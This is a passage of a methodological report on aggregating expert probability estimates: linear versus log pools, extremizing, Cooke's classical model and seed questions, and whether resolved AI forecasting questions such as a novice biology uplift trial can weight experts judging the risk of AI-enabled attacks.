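If the experts all started from 0.1%, their evidence on balance points towards danger, and a factor of 2 takes the pooled probability past the threshold, but if they all started from 1%, the same answers point towards safety. Experts have no agreed base rate for attacks that a new AI model makes possible, so an analyst would have to ask them what they believed before seeing the evidence.

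The factor of 1.73 in the table, roughly the square root of 3, comes from theory. In *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, Neyman and Roughgarden (2021) asked which rule does best when an adversary chooses what each expert knows. They measured how much each rule reduces squared error from the starting point, as a share of the reduction possible with all the experts' information. With five experts, averaging guarantees at least 34% of that reduction and a suitably extremized average at least 41%, while trusting one expert at random can guarantee only 20%. The best extremizing factor approaches the square root of 3 as the panel grows.

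These guarantees require that each additional expert's information be worth less than the last one's, in a precise sense. Without that condition, no rule can guarantee anything. For example, if two people each see a different one of two coin flips and must estimate the probability that the flips differ, both will always say 50%, though together they know the answer. The result also concerns averages of the probabilities themselves, so applying the factor to log-odds, as in the table, is an extrapolation. Applying the factor directly to the linear pool, with a starting point of 0.1%, gives 3.9%.

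An analyst without such a guarantee has to tune the correction on past questions. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) estimates the correction's starting point and amount from many similar problems. Ranjan and Gneiting's remedy, the *beta-transformed linear pool*, passes the average through an adjustable curve. *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) estimates the shape of that curve from training data. Weather forecasters have plenty of such data, but a panel on AI-enabled attacks has no comparable record. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) criticizes such corrections more broadly as ad hoc repairs to an average based on the wrong model of forecasting.

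### How the rules have done on resolved questions

On questions whose answers are known, the log scale has mostly done better. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* cites both Satopää and colleagues and Sevilla (2021) for the benefits of extremizing in practice. Satopää and colleagues pooled the answers of about 1,300 forecasters to 69 geopolitical questions. The extremized geometric mean of odds did best, and the version without extremizing still beat both the average and the median. Sevilla compared methods on 899 resolved yes-or-no questions from the public forecasting site Metaculus. In the results below, recent forecasts have more weight than old ones. The Brier score is the average squared error, and the log score is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability given to what actually happened. Lower is better for both.

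| Rule | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 0.122 | 0.392 |
| Median | 0.121 | 0.381 |
| Log pool | 0.116 | 0.370 |
| Linear pool, extremized from 50% (factor 1.60) | 0.112 | 0.355 |
| Log pool, extremized from 50% (factor 1.55) | 0.111 | 0.350 |
| Log pool, extremized from 36% (factor about 1.73) | 0.106 | 0.340 |

The log pool beats the linear pool, but the gap nearly closes once the analyst extremizes both. Much of the log pool's advantage therefore seems to come from starting out more extreme, which helps when forecasters are underconfident. *Probability aggregation in time-series* (2014) found that geopolitical forecasters were underconfident at every level of self-rated expertise, but nobody has shown this for experts on AI-enabled attacks.

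The results in the lower half of the table also benefit from hindsight. The factors 1.60 and 1.55 are those that scored best on these same questions, and 36% is the share of the questions that turned out "yes", which nobody knew in advance. On an overlapping set of 847 questions, a factor of 2.5, which had looked reasonable from the geopolitical data, gave a worse log score than no extremizing. By Metaculus's own measure, its forecasters were 22% underconfident before 2020 and only 4% afterwards, so a factor that suited the older questions would probably be too large for newer ones.

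We can learn little from this about probabilities under 1%. The script that Sevilla adapted for the comparison put forecasts on a scale from 1% to 99%, which made A's and D's answers indistinguishable. Squared error would reveal little even with a finer scale. If no attack happens, the panel's linear pool scores 0.0005 and its log pool 0.00001, a difference too small to notice among ordinary questions with scores around 0.12. To favour 0.32% over 2.28% by twenty to one, an analyst would need about 150 independent questions of this kind, all resolved without the event.

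Choosing a score also involves judging which errors matter. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) proves that, for many scoring rules, a particular pool guarantees the largest improvement over trusting a randomly chosen expert. This is the linear pool for the Brier score and the log pool for the log score. If two experts say 10% and 50%, averaging them to 30% improves the expected Brier score by 0.04 whether or not the event happens, and the log pool, 25%, improves the expected log score by 0.11 in both cases. Forecasts of 0.01% and 1% get nearly the same Brier score, but their log scores are far apart if the event happens. So the choice of pool depends partly on how much it matters to tell very small probabilities from each other.

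### Averaging ranges

Experts often give a range as well as a best guess, and an analyst can average ranges in two ways. One is to average whole distributions, which is the linear pool again. For each value, the analyst takes the mean probability the experts give to the truth being below that value. The other is to average quantiles, taking separate means of the experts' 5% points, medians and 95% points.

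Suppose B thinks that between 1% and 3% of graduates could complete a laboratory task with an AI model's help, D thinks that between 11% and 13% could, and each considers all values in their own range equally likely. Averaging their distributions and averaging their quantiles both give a mean of 7%. Averaging the distributions gives a 90% range from 1.2% to 12.8%, with no probability between 3% and 11%. Averaging the quantiles gives a narrow 90% range, from 6.1% to 7.9%, that contains only values both experts ruled out.

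For an AI panel whose experts' ranges barely overlap, averaging the distributions seems safer than averaging their quantiles, though averaging quantiles often looks better in theory. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) shows that if the experts' distributions are calibrated, their average is too wide by an amount proportional to how much the experts disagree. Under a common scoring rule and some further assumptions, averaging quantiles is better calibrated, though still underconfident. But B and D can't both be right, so at least one is overconfident, and averaging quantiles hides that. It also requires choosing a scale, because the quantiles of a quantity that spans factors of a thousand have different arithmetic and geometric means. Averaging distributions avoids this choice, since the chance that the truth is below 1% is the same on any scale.

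### Rival models or noisy readings

The best argument for using the linear pool with a danger threshold is that expected harm is proportional to probability. If an attack would kill 100,000 people, the five experts' estimates imply 10, 100, 300, 1,000 and 10,000 expected deaths a year, an average of 2,282. The linear pool gives that figure, while the log pool gives 319. If each expert stands for a rival model of how attacks happen, and each model has a one-in-five chance of being right, then the chance of an attack is the average, 2.28%, and a low answer from A doesn't reduce E's contribution to it.

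The log pool makes more sense if the experts are all estimating the same quantity and tend to err by factors. If the true chance is 0.3% and two experts are off by a factor of ten in opposite directions, their estimates will be 0.03% and 3%. The geometric mean recovers 0.3%, while the average is 1.5%. Anthropic took a geometric mean of its staff's estimates of their own productivity gains, which are also ratios. Kahn derives a weighted log pool from a Bayesian model of this sort, but Baccelli and Stewart find in *Support for Geometric Pooling* that full Bayesian reasoning leads to log pools only under restrictive conditions.

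Even on this view, 0.32% is too low for calculating expected harm. It is the median of the distribution the analyst should hold for the true chance, and the mean is higher because that distribution has a long upper tail. If the experts' errors are independent and about as large as the panel's spread suggests, the mean is roughly 0.6%, which is about twice the log pool but still below the threshold.

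The opposing worry is that one very high estimate can dominate a linear pool and drive the decision. In a comment on *Average probabilities, not log odds*, a critic imagines ten people estimating the chance that a lottery ticket wins. Nine say one in 100 million and the tenth says one in ten. The average is about one in 100, which makes the ticket look like a bargain. A reply changes the question to the chance of catching a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence. Nine people reason from the length of the sequence and say one in 100 million. The tenth has looked the sequence up, found it in every known variant of the virus behind COVID-19, and says one in ten. The estimates are the same as in the lottery example, but here the outlier is the person to listen to.

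On AI-enabled attacks, the experts seem to disagree more because they hold different models than because of random error. Half the gap between B and E came from their estimates of how many people would try, and no trial can show that either made an error there. That favours the linear pool for threshold decisions, provided that E has understood the question and can explain the answer. The linear pool can reach 1% without much confidence in E. If the other four experts share the remaining weight equally, E needs about 7% of the weight for the linear pool to reach 1%, compared with 46% for the log pool.

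## How does Cooke's model weight experts, and does it beat equal weights?

E's weight mostly determines whether the panel's linear pool exceeds the 1% threshold. In Roger Cooke's *classical model*, the analyst tests every expert on seed questions and turns the scores into weights for a linear pool. The model is named after classical hypothesis testing, which it uses to calculate the main score.

### From ten answers to a weight

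Experts usually answer each question by giving their 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for the true value. An expert who answers 20, 30 and 40 thinks the true value has a 5% chance of being below 20, an even chance of being below 30 and a 5% chance of being above 40. These percentiles divide the possible values into four bins. If the expert judges the uncertainty correctly, true values should fall into the bins with probabilities p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05).

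After N seed questions, the analyst works out the share of true values in each bin, s = (s₁, s₂, s₃, s₄), and measures how far these shares are from p:

I(s, p) = s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄).

I(s, p) is zero for a perfect match and grows with the mismatch. An empty bin adds nothing to it. *TU Delft expert judgment data base* (Cooke and Goossens, 2008) explains that if the expert is perfectly calibrated and the seeds are independent, 2N·I(s, p) approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The *calibration score* is the p-value from that distribution, the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance.

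Suppose B and E each answer ten seeds.

| | Below 5th percentile | 5th to 50th | 50th to 95th | Above 95th | 2N·I(s, p) | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected number | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | | |
| B | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| E | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 6.22 | 0.10 |

B's score is the highest possible with ten seeds, because each bin must hold a whole number of true values. An expert whose ranges caught all ten values, five on each side of the median, would score only 0.55, since ranges that never miss look too wide. A near miss also counts the same as a large one. The score does penalise bias, and would be about 0.001 if all ten values fell inside an expert's ranges but below the medians.

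The *information score* measures how narrow an expert's ranges are compared with a background distribution. The background is usually flat over an interval that covers every expert's answers and the true value, plus a margin of 10% at each end. If the experts think in orders of magnitude, the analyst uses a logarithmic scale. For one question, the score is the sum of pᵢ ln(pᵢ/rᵢ), where rᵢ is the share of the background interval that lies in bin i. On a background from 0 to 60, answers of 20, 30 and 40 score 0.70, and halving the range to 25, 30 and 35 raises the score to 1.31. The analyst then averages the scores over all the seeds. A common variant uses a separate score for each question, so that experts lose weight on questions where they give wide ranges.

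An expert's weight is proportional to

calibration score × information score,

or zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off. If B and E are equally informative and both pass the cut-off, B gets 89% of their combined weight and E gets 11%. Narrow ranges could not make up for E's extra misses. According to Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, information scores within a panel typically differ by a factor of less than three, while calibration scores differ by several orders of magnitude. Even if E were three times as informative as B, E would get only 27%.

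Suppose A, C and D do as well on the seed questions as B, and all five experts are equally informative. E's weight falls to 3%, and the panel's linear pool drops from 2.28% to 0.64%, below the danger threshold. If E has the good score and the other four have the bad one, E gets 67% of the weight and the pool rises to 6.8%. Two more misses on ten seed questions about other topics could therefore determine whether the AI model needs safeguards.

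Cooke describes three ways to choose the cut-off. The analyst can fix it at a conventional level such as 0.05, set it so low that every expert keeps some weight, or choose the value that gives the pool the highest product of calibration and information. The last method typically gives weight to only one or two experts. Here, any cut-off between 0.10 and 0.83 would remove E.

### Does honesty pay?

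Narrow ranges raise the information score, so experts might be tempted to report ranges narrower than they believe. Cooke proved that, in the long run, experts maximise their expected weight only by stating their true beliefs. Suppose an expert reports their private 10th and 90th percentiles as the 5th and 95th. They should then expect the true value to fall outside their range two times in ten instead of one. Over hundreds of seed questions, the extra misses would become obvious, and the calibration score would fall below the cut-off. The proof requires a cut-off but does not determine its value.

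But nobody answers hundreds of seed questions. Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, questioned whether the rule gives experts a reason to be honest about each quantity. Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani (2014) report critics' charge that the rule may reward experts who manipulate their percentiles.

With ten seeds the charge has some merit. Suppose an expert has bell-shaped beliefs and the honest answers, on the background from 0 to 60, are always 20, 30 and 40. Narrowing the range to about 22 to 38, as just described, lowers the expected calibration score from 0.44 to 0.36 but raises the information score from 0.70 to 0.92, and the expected product rises by about 5%. An expert whose honest range was 25 to 35 would lose about 5% by doing the same, so the incentives to cheat and to be honest are both small.

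### Do the weights hold up on fresh questions?

There is a good case for testing experts. Colson and Cooke report in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 studies from 2006 to 2015 were statistically accurate. Equal weights can still be good enough if the experts' errors offset one another.

Cooke and Goossens compared performance weights with equal weights on 45 panels with 521 experts, in fields from nuclear safety to banking. They scored each pool as they would an expert, by multiplying its calibration and information scores. In 27 panels, the performance-weighted pool beat both the equal-weight pool and the best single expert. In another 15, the best expert received all the weight, so the pool was the same as that expert. Equal weights scored highest in one panel and the best expert in two. They used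 the same seed questions to set the weights and to score the pools, which overstates the performance of any method fitted to data.

A fair test must use questions that were not used to set the weights. The quantities the experts were brought in to estimate seldom become known, so researchers hold back some of the seed questions. Clemen removed one seed question at a time, set the weights on the rest and predicted the answer to the missing one. Performance weights beat equal weights in 9 of 14 studies. If the two methods were equally good, performance weights would win in at least 9 about one time in five.

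Cooke replied that this method is biased against performance weights. Suppose one expert always gives a coin an 80% chance of heads and another always gives it 20%. After five heads and five tails, they deserve equal weight, and the pooled chance of heads is 50%. If the analyst removes one of the tails, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second, and the pooled chance of the missing tail is only 32%. Removing a head likewise lowers the pooled chance of heads to 32%. Over ten tosses, the procedure makes the pool look about a hundred times worse than it is. The coin example exaggerates the problem, but removing a single seed question can change a real expert's calibration score by a factor of three or more.

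Eggstaff and colleagues tried every possible split of the seed questions in each of 62 studies, setting the weights on one part and testing them on the rest. Performance weights did better overall than equal weights in 45 studies. Their medians were also closer to the truth in 74% of about 75 million predictions, so the advantage doesn't depend on Cooke's own scoring method.

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, applied a corrected version of the same computer code to 33 newer studies. They preferred to use 80% of the seeds to set the weights, because the resulting weights are more stable and closer to those an analyst would use. With these splits, performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand times. The result is weaker when fewer seeds are used to set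 the weights, and at 20%, performance weights won in only 19 studies. But an 80% split of ten seeds leaves only two questions for the test.

On the held-back seeds, the performance-weighted pools had about three-quarters of the equal-weight pools' calibration score and twice their information score, so their advantage on new questions came from narrower ranges. The average advantage in the product of the two scores was a factor of 1.44, compared with 3.36 when the weights were tested on the same seeds used to set them. Colson and Cooke consider the lower calibration a small loss, since calibration scores within a panel often differ by a factor of ten thousand. They are probably right for someone choosing a single best estimate, but a regulator who worries about the upper end of the range might still prefer the equal-weight pool's wider range.

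For best estimates, much of the improvement comes from asking experts about their uncertainty. *Expert Forecasting with and without Uncertainty Quantification and Weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) compared three kinds of forecast on 580 seeds. Taking the median of the experts' pooled distributions improved on combining their medians by 46% with equal weights and by 65% with performance weights. A panel on AI danger without seeds could still get the gain from pooling distributions with equal weights.

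Independent tests are scarce and less favourable to performance weights. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage for performance weights in 28 studies, but no significant advantage when they extended the work to 40. Colson and Cooke object that Lin and Cheng removed one seed question at a time and that Lin and Cheng's figures differ from those of the standard software. Cooke wrote or co-wrote most of the favourable tests, and one of Eggstaff's co-authors has since published with Cooke.

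### Shuffling the experts

Equal weighting makes most sense if experts' scores differ only by luck. Marti, Mazzuchi and Cooke (2021), in *Are Performance Weights Beneficial?*, tested whether they do, using 44 studies. For each seed question, they randomly reassigned the panel's answers among its members, creating imaginary experts whose answers came from a mix of people. They repeated this 1,000 times per study. If the real experts differed only by luck, the real panel's scores should resemble those of the shuffled panels.

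Luck alone usually did not explain the differences between experts' scores. In 33 of the 44 studies, the real panel's average calibration score was higher than in at least 80% of the imaginary panels made by shuffling the experts' answers. The worst real expert also tended to score lower than the worst imaginary one, because shuffling spreads a bad judge's answers around. If only luck were at work, the chance of results this lopsided across the studies would be below one in a thousand on each of the four measures (the panel's average, spread, best score and worst score). Cooke later estimated from 58 studies that luck might be the whole explanation in a fifth to a quarter of panels.

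The test shows that an expert who does well on some seed questions tends to do well on others in the same sitting. Marti and colleagues take this as evidence of lasting differences between experts, not just one expert having a good day. But a good day would improve all of an expert's answers, and shuffling would break up that pattern too. The test doesn't show whether the skill lasts or extends to the questions that matter.

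### Are ten seeds enough?

The usual number of seeds is ten. The outer bins have a probability of 5% each, so ten seeds give an expected 0.5 observations in each of them. A common rule for this kind of statistical test is to have at least five expected observations in every bin, which would take 100 seeds. Analysts often relax the rule to one expected observation, which would still take 20.

Luck therefore affects the scores a lot. If two experts were both perfectly calibrated and answered ten independent seeds each, one would still score at least eight times as high as the other, the gap between B and E, about one time in twelve. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) reports Clemen's view that the method probably needs more than ten seeds. It also cites Bolger and Rowe, who argued in 2015 that ten seeds cannot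 establish whether experts are calibrated, and that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments. They added that the weights are themselves uncertain, a problem that equal weighting avoids.

Cooke agrees that ten seed questions reveal only large differences between experts, and defends the number as a compromise because experts have limited patience. The defence relies on large differences being normal. In the 33 newer studies, the best expert's calibration score was typically about 890,000 times the worst expert's, and detecting a gap that large does not take 1,546 judgments. This is a good reason to reduce the weight of very bad judges, but a poor reason to divide weight finely among the rest or give all of it to the top scorer.

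A few unusual seed questions can also determine which experts get little or no weight. Williams and colleagues used ten seed questions to weight three specialists who were helping to plan a trial of a test for motor neurone disease. One specialist got no weight, and the other two got 52% and 48%. Four of the seed questions required answers as a number of people per 100,000 instead of a percentage. Without those four, the excluded specialist would have had the largest weight, 45%, and the others 26% and 29%. That specialist may have had trouble with the scale rather than the subject.

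More seed questions help when the panel is made up of language models, which don't tire. In *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, Zheng and Zhang (2026) pooled seven language models on a multiple-choice benchmark, using weights from a logarithmic score instead of Cooke's p-value. Accuracy rose from 85.9% with five seed questions per subject to 87.4% with fifty, compared with 83.8% for equal weights.

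### Two panels on melting ice

Two panels on how much the melting of ice sheets will raise the sea show what the weights can change. These are the scores of their pools on the seed questions, from Cooke's table:

| Panel | Experts | Seeds | Calibration, equal weights | Calibration, performance weights | Information, equal weights | Information, performance weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 10 | 11 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 1.04 |
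| 2018 | 20 | 16 | 0.13 | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.93 |

By Cooke's rule of thumb, doubling the information score roughly halves the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles. The weights in the 2012 panel therefore narrowed the pool's ranges on the seed questions by about half. Someone planning sea defences for the worst plausible case might build quite differently if the forecasts narrowed by as much.

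The 2012 panel did less well when Colson and Cooke set the weights on 80% of its seeds and tested them on the rest. The performance-weighted pool's average score was 12% lower than the equal-weight pool's. Their test used a single set of weights for all questions. If calculated from all eleven seeds, such a set would have given one expert all the weight. The 2018 panel had more seeds and a much worse equal-weight pool, so its performance weights look easier to justify, but its scores also come from the seeds used to set those weights.

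### What the seeds have to be like

Cooke and Goossens would use expert judgment only where measurements of related quantities can supply the seeds, as fish-catch statistics did for the Great Lakes panel. Everyone involved must then accept that an expert who was badly overconfident about the related quantities should get less weight on the target quantity.

The seed questions should also require the same kind of judgment as the target questions. An expert on AI-enabled attacks has to quantify rare human behaviour, and skill at predicting benchmark scores may not carry over to that. Williams and colleagues repeat advice to prefer questions about the future over questions about the past, and questions from the field itself over those from an adjacent one. They could not fully follow this advice because the only data on the new diagnostic test came from the experts themselves, so their seed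 questions had to be about existing methods.

The calibration score treats the seeds as independent, but they may not be. In a study of Dutch property, Cooke and Goossens used 16 office-rent indices as seeds, from four cities over four quarters. Twelve of the 16 fell below the equal-weight pool's medians, and the pool's calibration score was only 0.06. Rents in neighbouring cities tend to move together, so a single surprise about the market could have counted against the pool many times. Seeds about AI progress would have the same weakness if they all depended on how fast models improve.

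If there are no suitable seeds, the formula rewards narrow ranges regardless of accuracy. With N = 0, every expert's calibration score is 1, so the weights depend only on who gave the narrowest ranges. Cooke and Goossens advise analysts in this case to give up on performance weights and choose a more modest goal. One option is to balance the interests involved by giving equal weight to equal numbers of experts from each group of stakeholders. The other is a census of expert opinion, in which weights reflect how common a view is in the field. They quote guidance on earthquake hazards from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, under which an outlier on a panel of five might get a weight of 1/100 instead of 1/5. Giving E that weight would lower the pooled estimate from 2.28% to 0.45% only because few experts share E's opinion.

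## Can AI questions that have since been answered replace seed questions?

There are no seed questions about AI-enabled attacks, but some closely related questions now have answers. Researchers have measured how much AI models help novices in a laboratory, and models have passed tests that experts thought they were years from passing. Many experts made forecasts of these results, so an analyst could score the forecasts and weight the experts by their scores. The scores can identify badly overconfident experts, but they are a much poorer guide to whose estimate of an attack to trust, because the experts' ranking depends on which answered questions the analyst picks.

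### What 77 forecasters expected of 153 novices

The closest match to a seed question so far comes from a trial by Active Site, a research nonprofit that measures what AI can do in biology (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). Active Site randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models of mid-2025, with the models' safety filters off. Participants had eight weeks to attempt a set of tasks that together resemble making a virus. Five of the 76 people without models completed all three core tasks, the trial's main measure, as did four of the 77 people with models.

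Before the results came in, Parry and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict both success rates. The last two columns follow from the first two.

| | Internet only | With models | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% | 2.0 | 8 points |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% | 1.3 | 10 points |
| All 77 forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% | 2.3 | 15 points |
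| Trial result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 | −1.4 points |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. Most forecasters guessed too high, by more than chance can explain. If the true success rate with models had been 27%, only about one such trial in a million would have had four or fewer successes. Even at the superforecasters' 16%, only about one in 280 would have. The trial's planners did worse than the superforecasters. To decide how many people to recruit, they assumed success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them.

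The superforecasters predicted success rates best and the virologists worst, though the samples are small and none of the differences between groups that Parry and colleagues tested was statistically significant. But the trial was about uplift, and the order can change when the experts are judged on that. Using evidence from all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models multiplied the chance of completing the core tasks by 1.32, with a 95% range from 0.69 to 2.35. The virologists' medians imply a ratio of 1.33, so they were about right on how much a model would help, even though they greatly overrated novices. A ratio of medians is only a rough stand-in for what individual virologists believed, but an analyst who used it as a seed might give the virologists the most weight, whereas using the success rates would mark them down.

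The ratio makes a poor seed question anyway, because the trial measured it so imprecisely. The 95% range also includes the superforecasters' 2.0 and the full panel's 2.25. Without the statistical model, the range is even wider, from 0.24 to 2.62. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that with so few successes, one or two lucky participants can swing the result. Hong and colleagues calculate that a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

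### The most accurate fifth

Parry and colleagues scored every forecaster on 12 questions about the trial. Like Cooke's formula, their scoring rule rewards both accuracy and narrow ranges. The top-scoring fifth consisted of ten superforecasters, five biosecurity experts and no virologists. This group's median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for all forecasters.

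That is a small change for a panel that disagrees so much, and a smaller ratio than the gap between any two neighbours among the five invented experts. The top scorers also disagreed widely. The middle half of their estimates ran from 0.01% to 0.725%, a factor of more than 70, compared with a factor of 200 for the whole panel. An analyst who kept only these 15 people would still have to decide how to pool their estimates.

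Some of the 15 were probably lucky. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019) uses simulated tournaments to show that even 100 questions are too few to identify the best forecasters reliably. Suppose 100 events each have an even chance of happening. One forecaster always gives the correct 50%, while 76 others say 30% or 70% at random for each event. There is about a three in four chance that at least one of the 76 will have a lower squared error than the perfect forecaster. With only 12 events, about 15 of the 76 would have a lower squared error.

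The trial's questions asked for quantities, which reveal more than yes-or-no answers do. But all 12 were about the same novices in the same laboratory, so they have the same weakness as the Dutch office rents. Anyone who expected novices to struggle would do well on most of them, whatever else they knew.

### A tournament that favours the other side

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews a larger set of answers, from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. In 2022, 169 domain experts and superforecasters forecast threats to humanity and tried to change each other's minds. Of the 172 questions, 38 now have answers. Four of these are about AI results that did happen: scores on three standard tests (MATH, MMLU and QuALITY) and a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Two others are about climate technology.

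| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% | Models reached the score |
| MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | Models reached the score |
| QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | Models reached the score |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | AI systems won gold |
| Cost of green hydrogen, 2024 | $4.50 per kg | $3.50 per kg | $7.50 per kg |
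| Carbon dioxide captured from the air, 2024 | 0.32 million tonnes | 0.60 million tonnes | 0.01 million tonnes |

On average, the superforecasters gave the four AI results a probability of 9.7%, and the domain experts gave them 24.6%. The superforecasters came closer on climate technology, and the two groups were about equally accurate across all the answered questions.

So superforecasters did better on the laboratory trial, and domain experts did better on the AI tests. Suppose A, B and C had forecast the four AI results as the superforecasters did, and D and E as the domain experts did. One simple rule weights each expert in proportion to the probability they gave to the full set of results. If the analyst treats the four results as independent, D and E each get 65 times as much weight as A, B or C, and the linear pool is 5.4%. If questions like the trial's instead gave A, B and C each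 65 times as much weight as D or E, the pool would be 0.19%. The two pools fall on opposite sides of the 1% danger threshold, even though the experts' opinions about attacks are the same in both cases.

In every row of the table, the superforecasters expected less change than the domain experts, which helped their accuracy where change was slow and hurt it where change was fast. The seeds may therefore measure how much change a person expects in general, and an analyst who chooses mostly software tests or mostly physical technologies partly determines which group scores better. An attack with a virus would depend on progress in both software and physical technology.

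Seed questions about rare events would also give good scores to someone who always expects nothing to happen, even though that person would be no help in recognising the first exception. Individual forecasters in the tournament failed to beat a rule that predicted no change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen.

Some answered questions barely help distinguish the more accurate experts from the less accurate ones. For example, most participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's biosecurity survey expected AI to match the top team on a virology test years later than it did. An error shared by most of the panel is little help in deciding whom to trust, but it is a good reason to doubt the whole panel's forecasts of when AI will gain other abilities.

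### From next year to 2100, and from skill to harm

Even a fair set of answered questions would mostly test short-range forecasting. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) describe their subject as having "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, but calls it an open problem how to extend weights based on track records to questions about the more distant future.

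The Forecasting Research Institute compared tournament participants' short-run accuracy with their beliefs about risks by 2100, and the correlations were all close to zero. Luck on the 38 short-run questions would hide part of any real correlation between skill and beliefs, and nobody can yet test whether short-range skill helps with long-range questions, because those answers are unknown. But accurate and inaccurate forecasters held similar views on average, so weighting by accuracy would hardly move the estimate of a large panel. In a panel of five, weights unrelated to the experts' views would shift the estimate at random. If one expert gets all the weight, the pooled estimate could be anything from A's 0.01% to E's 10%.

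The step from skill to harm is just as uncertain. The novices had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials, avoid the police or intend harm. Half the gap between B and E came from how many people would try, and predicting the trial's results well is not evidence that an expert can judge that number well.

The forecasters saw only a partial link between the trial's results and the risk of an outbreak. Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25% of novices with models succeeded, compared with 5% of those without. The median estimate of outbreak risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, so a fivefold difference in laboratory success roughly doubled the estimated risk. When 65 of the 77 forecasters learned the real results, 26 lowered their risk estimates, 30 did not change them and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and among the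 most accurate fifth it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

Evidence about different skills can also support opposite conclusions. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices worked on biology problems at a computer. With LLMs, their accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, a roughly fourfold increase in the odds of a correct answer. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) concludes from this trial and the laboratory trial that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. An expert who expected large uplift everywhere would therefore seem accurate if tested only against the computer trial, but not if tested against the laboratory one. Which trial matters more depends on which part of an attack is hardest, and experts disagree about that too.

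These results may be more useful as data than as a test of experts. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, notes that the trial established a baseline for novices' ability, which had been a major point of disagreement. Suppose E responds to the trial by cutting the estimate of laboratory success from 10% to 5%. E's estimate of the annual chance of an attack then falls from 10% to 5%, and the analyst doesn't have to decide whether E is a good forecaster.

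### Right for reasons that no longer hold

Seed questions about AI go out of date quickly. METR notes that developers released four new frontier models while the trial was running, and proposes repeating such trials about every six months. If each trial counts as roughly one independent seed, because the answers to its questions are correlated, collecting the customary ten would take five years. By then, the first few would be about models that hardly anyone uses.

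A question's age matters because two experts can give the same correct answer for different reasons. One may have expected the novices to fail because laboratory work takes hands-on skill that no text can teach, and another because the models of 2025 gave bad advice. Both would get the same score, even though the first would expect better models to help little and the second would expect them to help a lot.

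Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, studied the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models to find out why the models hadn't helped more. Only 12 of the 77 people with models completed one of the core tasks. Only 29 had gone into their final attempt with a plan that could have worked, so the success rate by hand may have been as high as 41% (12 of 29). The original analysis had suggested that 56 made the right choices in a preparatory step done at a computer, which made the work by hand look like the main obstacle. The models had often given wrong advice, and 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. Part of the reason the sceptics were right in 2025 has therefore gone, but only another trial can show how much difference that makes.

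Forecasts for such a trial already exist, and Active Site intends to repeat its study. After learning the 2025 results, Parry and colleagues' forecasters predicted a median success rate of 7% for novices using models in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in a 2030 repeat. The middle half of the 2026 forecasts ran from 6% to 7.5%. In a group of 77, the only whole number of successes in that range is five. Because these best guesses are so close together, the result would hardly distinguish most of the forecasters, and a big jump in the success rate would prove nearly all of them wrong. An analyst who wants to use the repeat as a seed question should also ask for ranges and for forecasts of the separate steps, where people who blame failures on the models should disagree with people who blame them on the novices' lack of manual skill.

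### A pass mark instead of a ranking

Answered questions may still support a minimum standard, even if they can't support precise weights. Lorenz and Fritz propose two conditions that any reliable estimator must meet. Its estimates must be accurate on similar questions that can be checked, and they must move in the right direction when relevant evidence arrives. Failing either condition disqualifies an estimator, but meeting both is only weak evidence that it is reliable. Agreement with human experts and sensible reasoning count only as supporting evidence.

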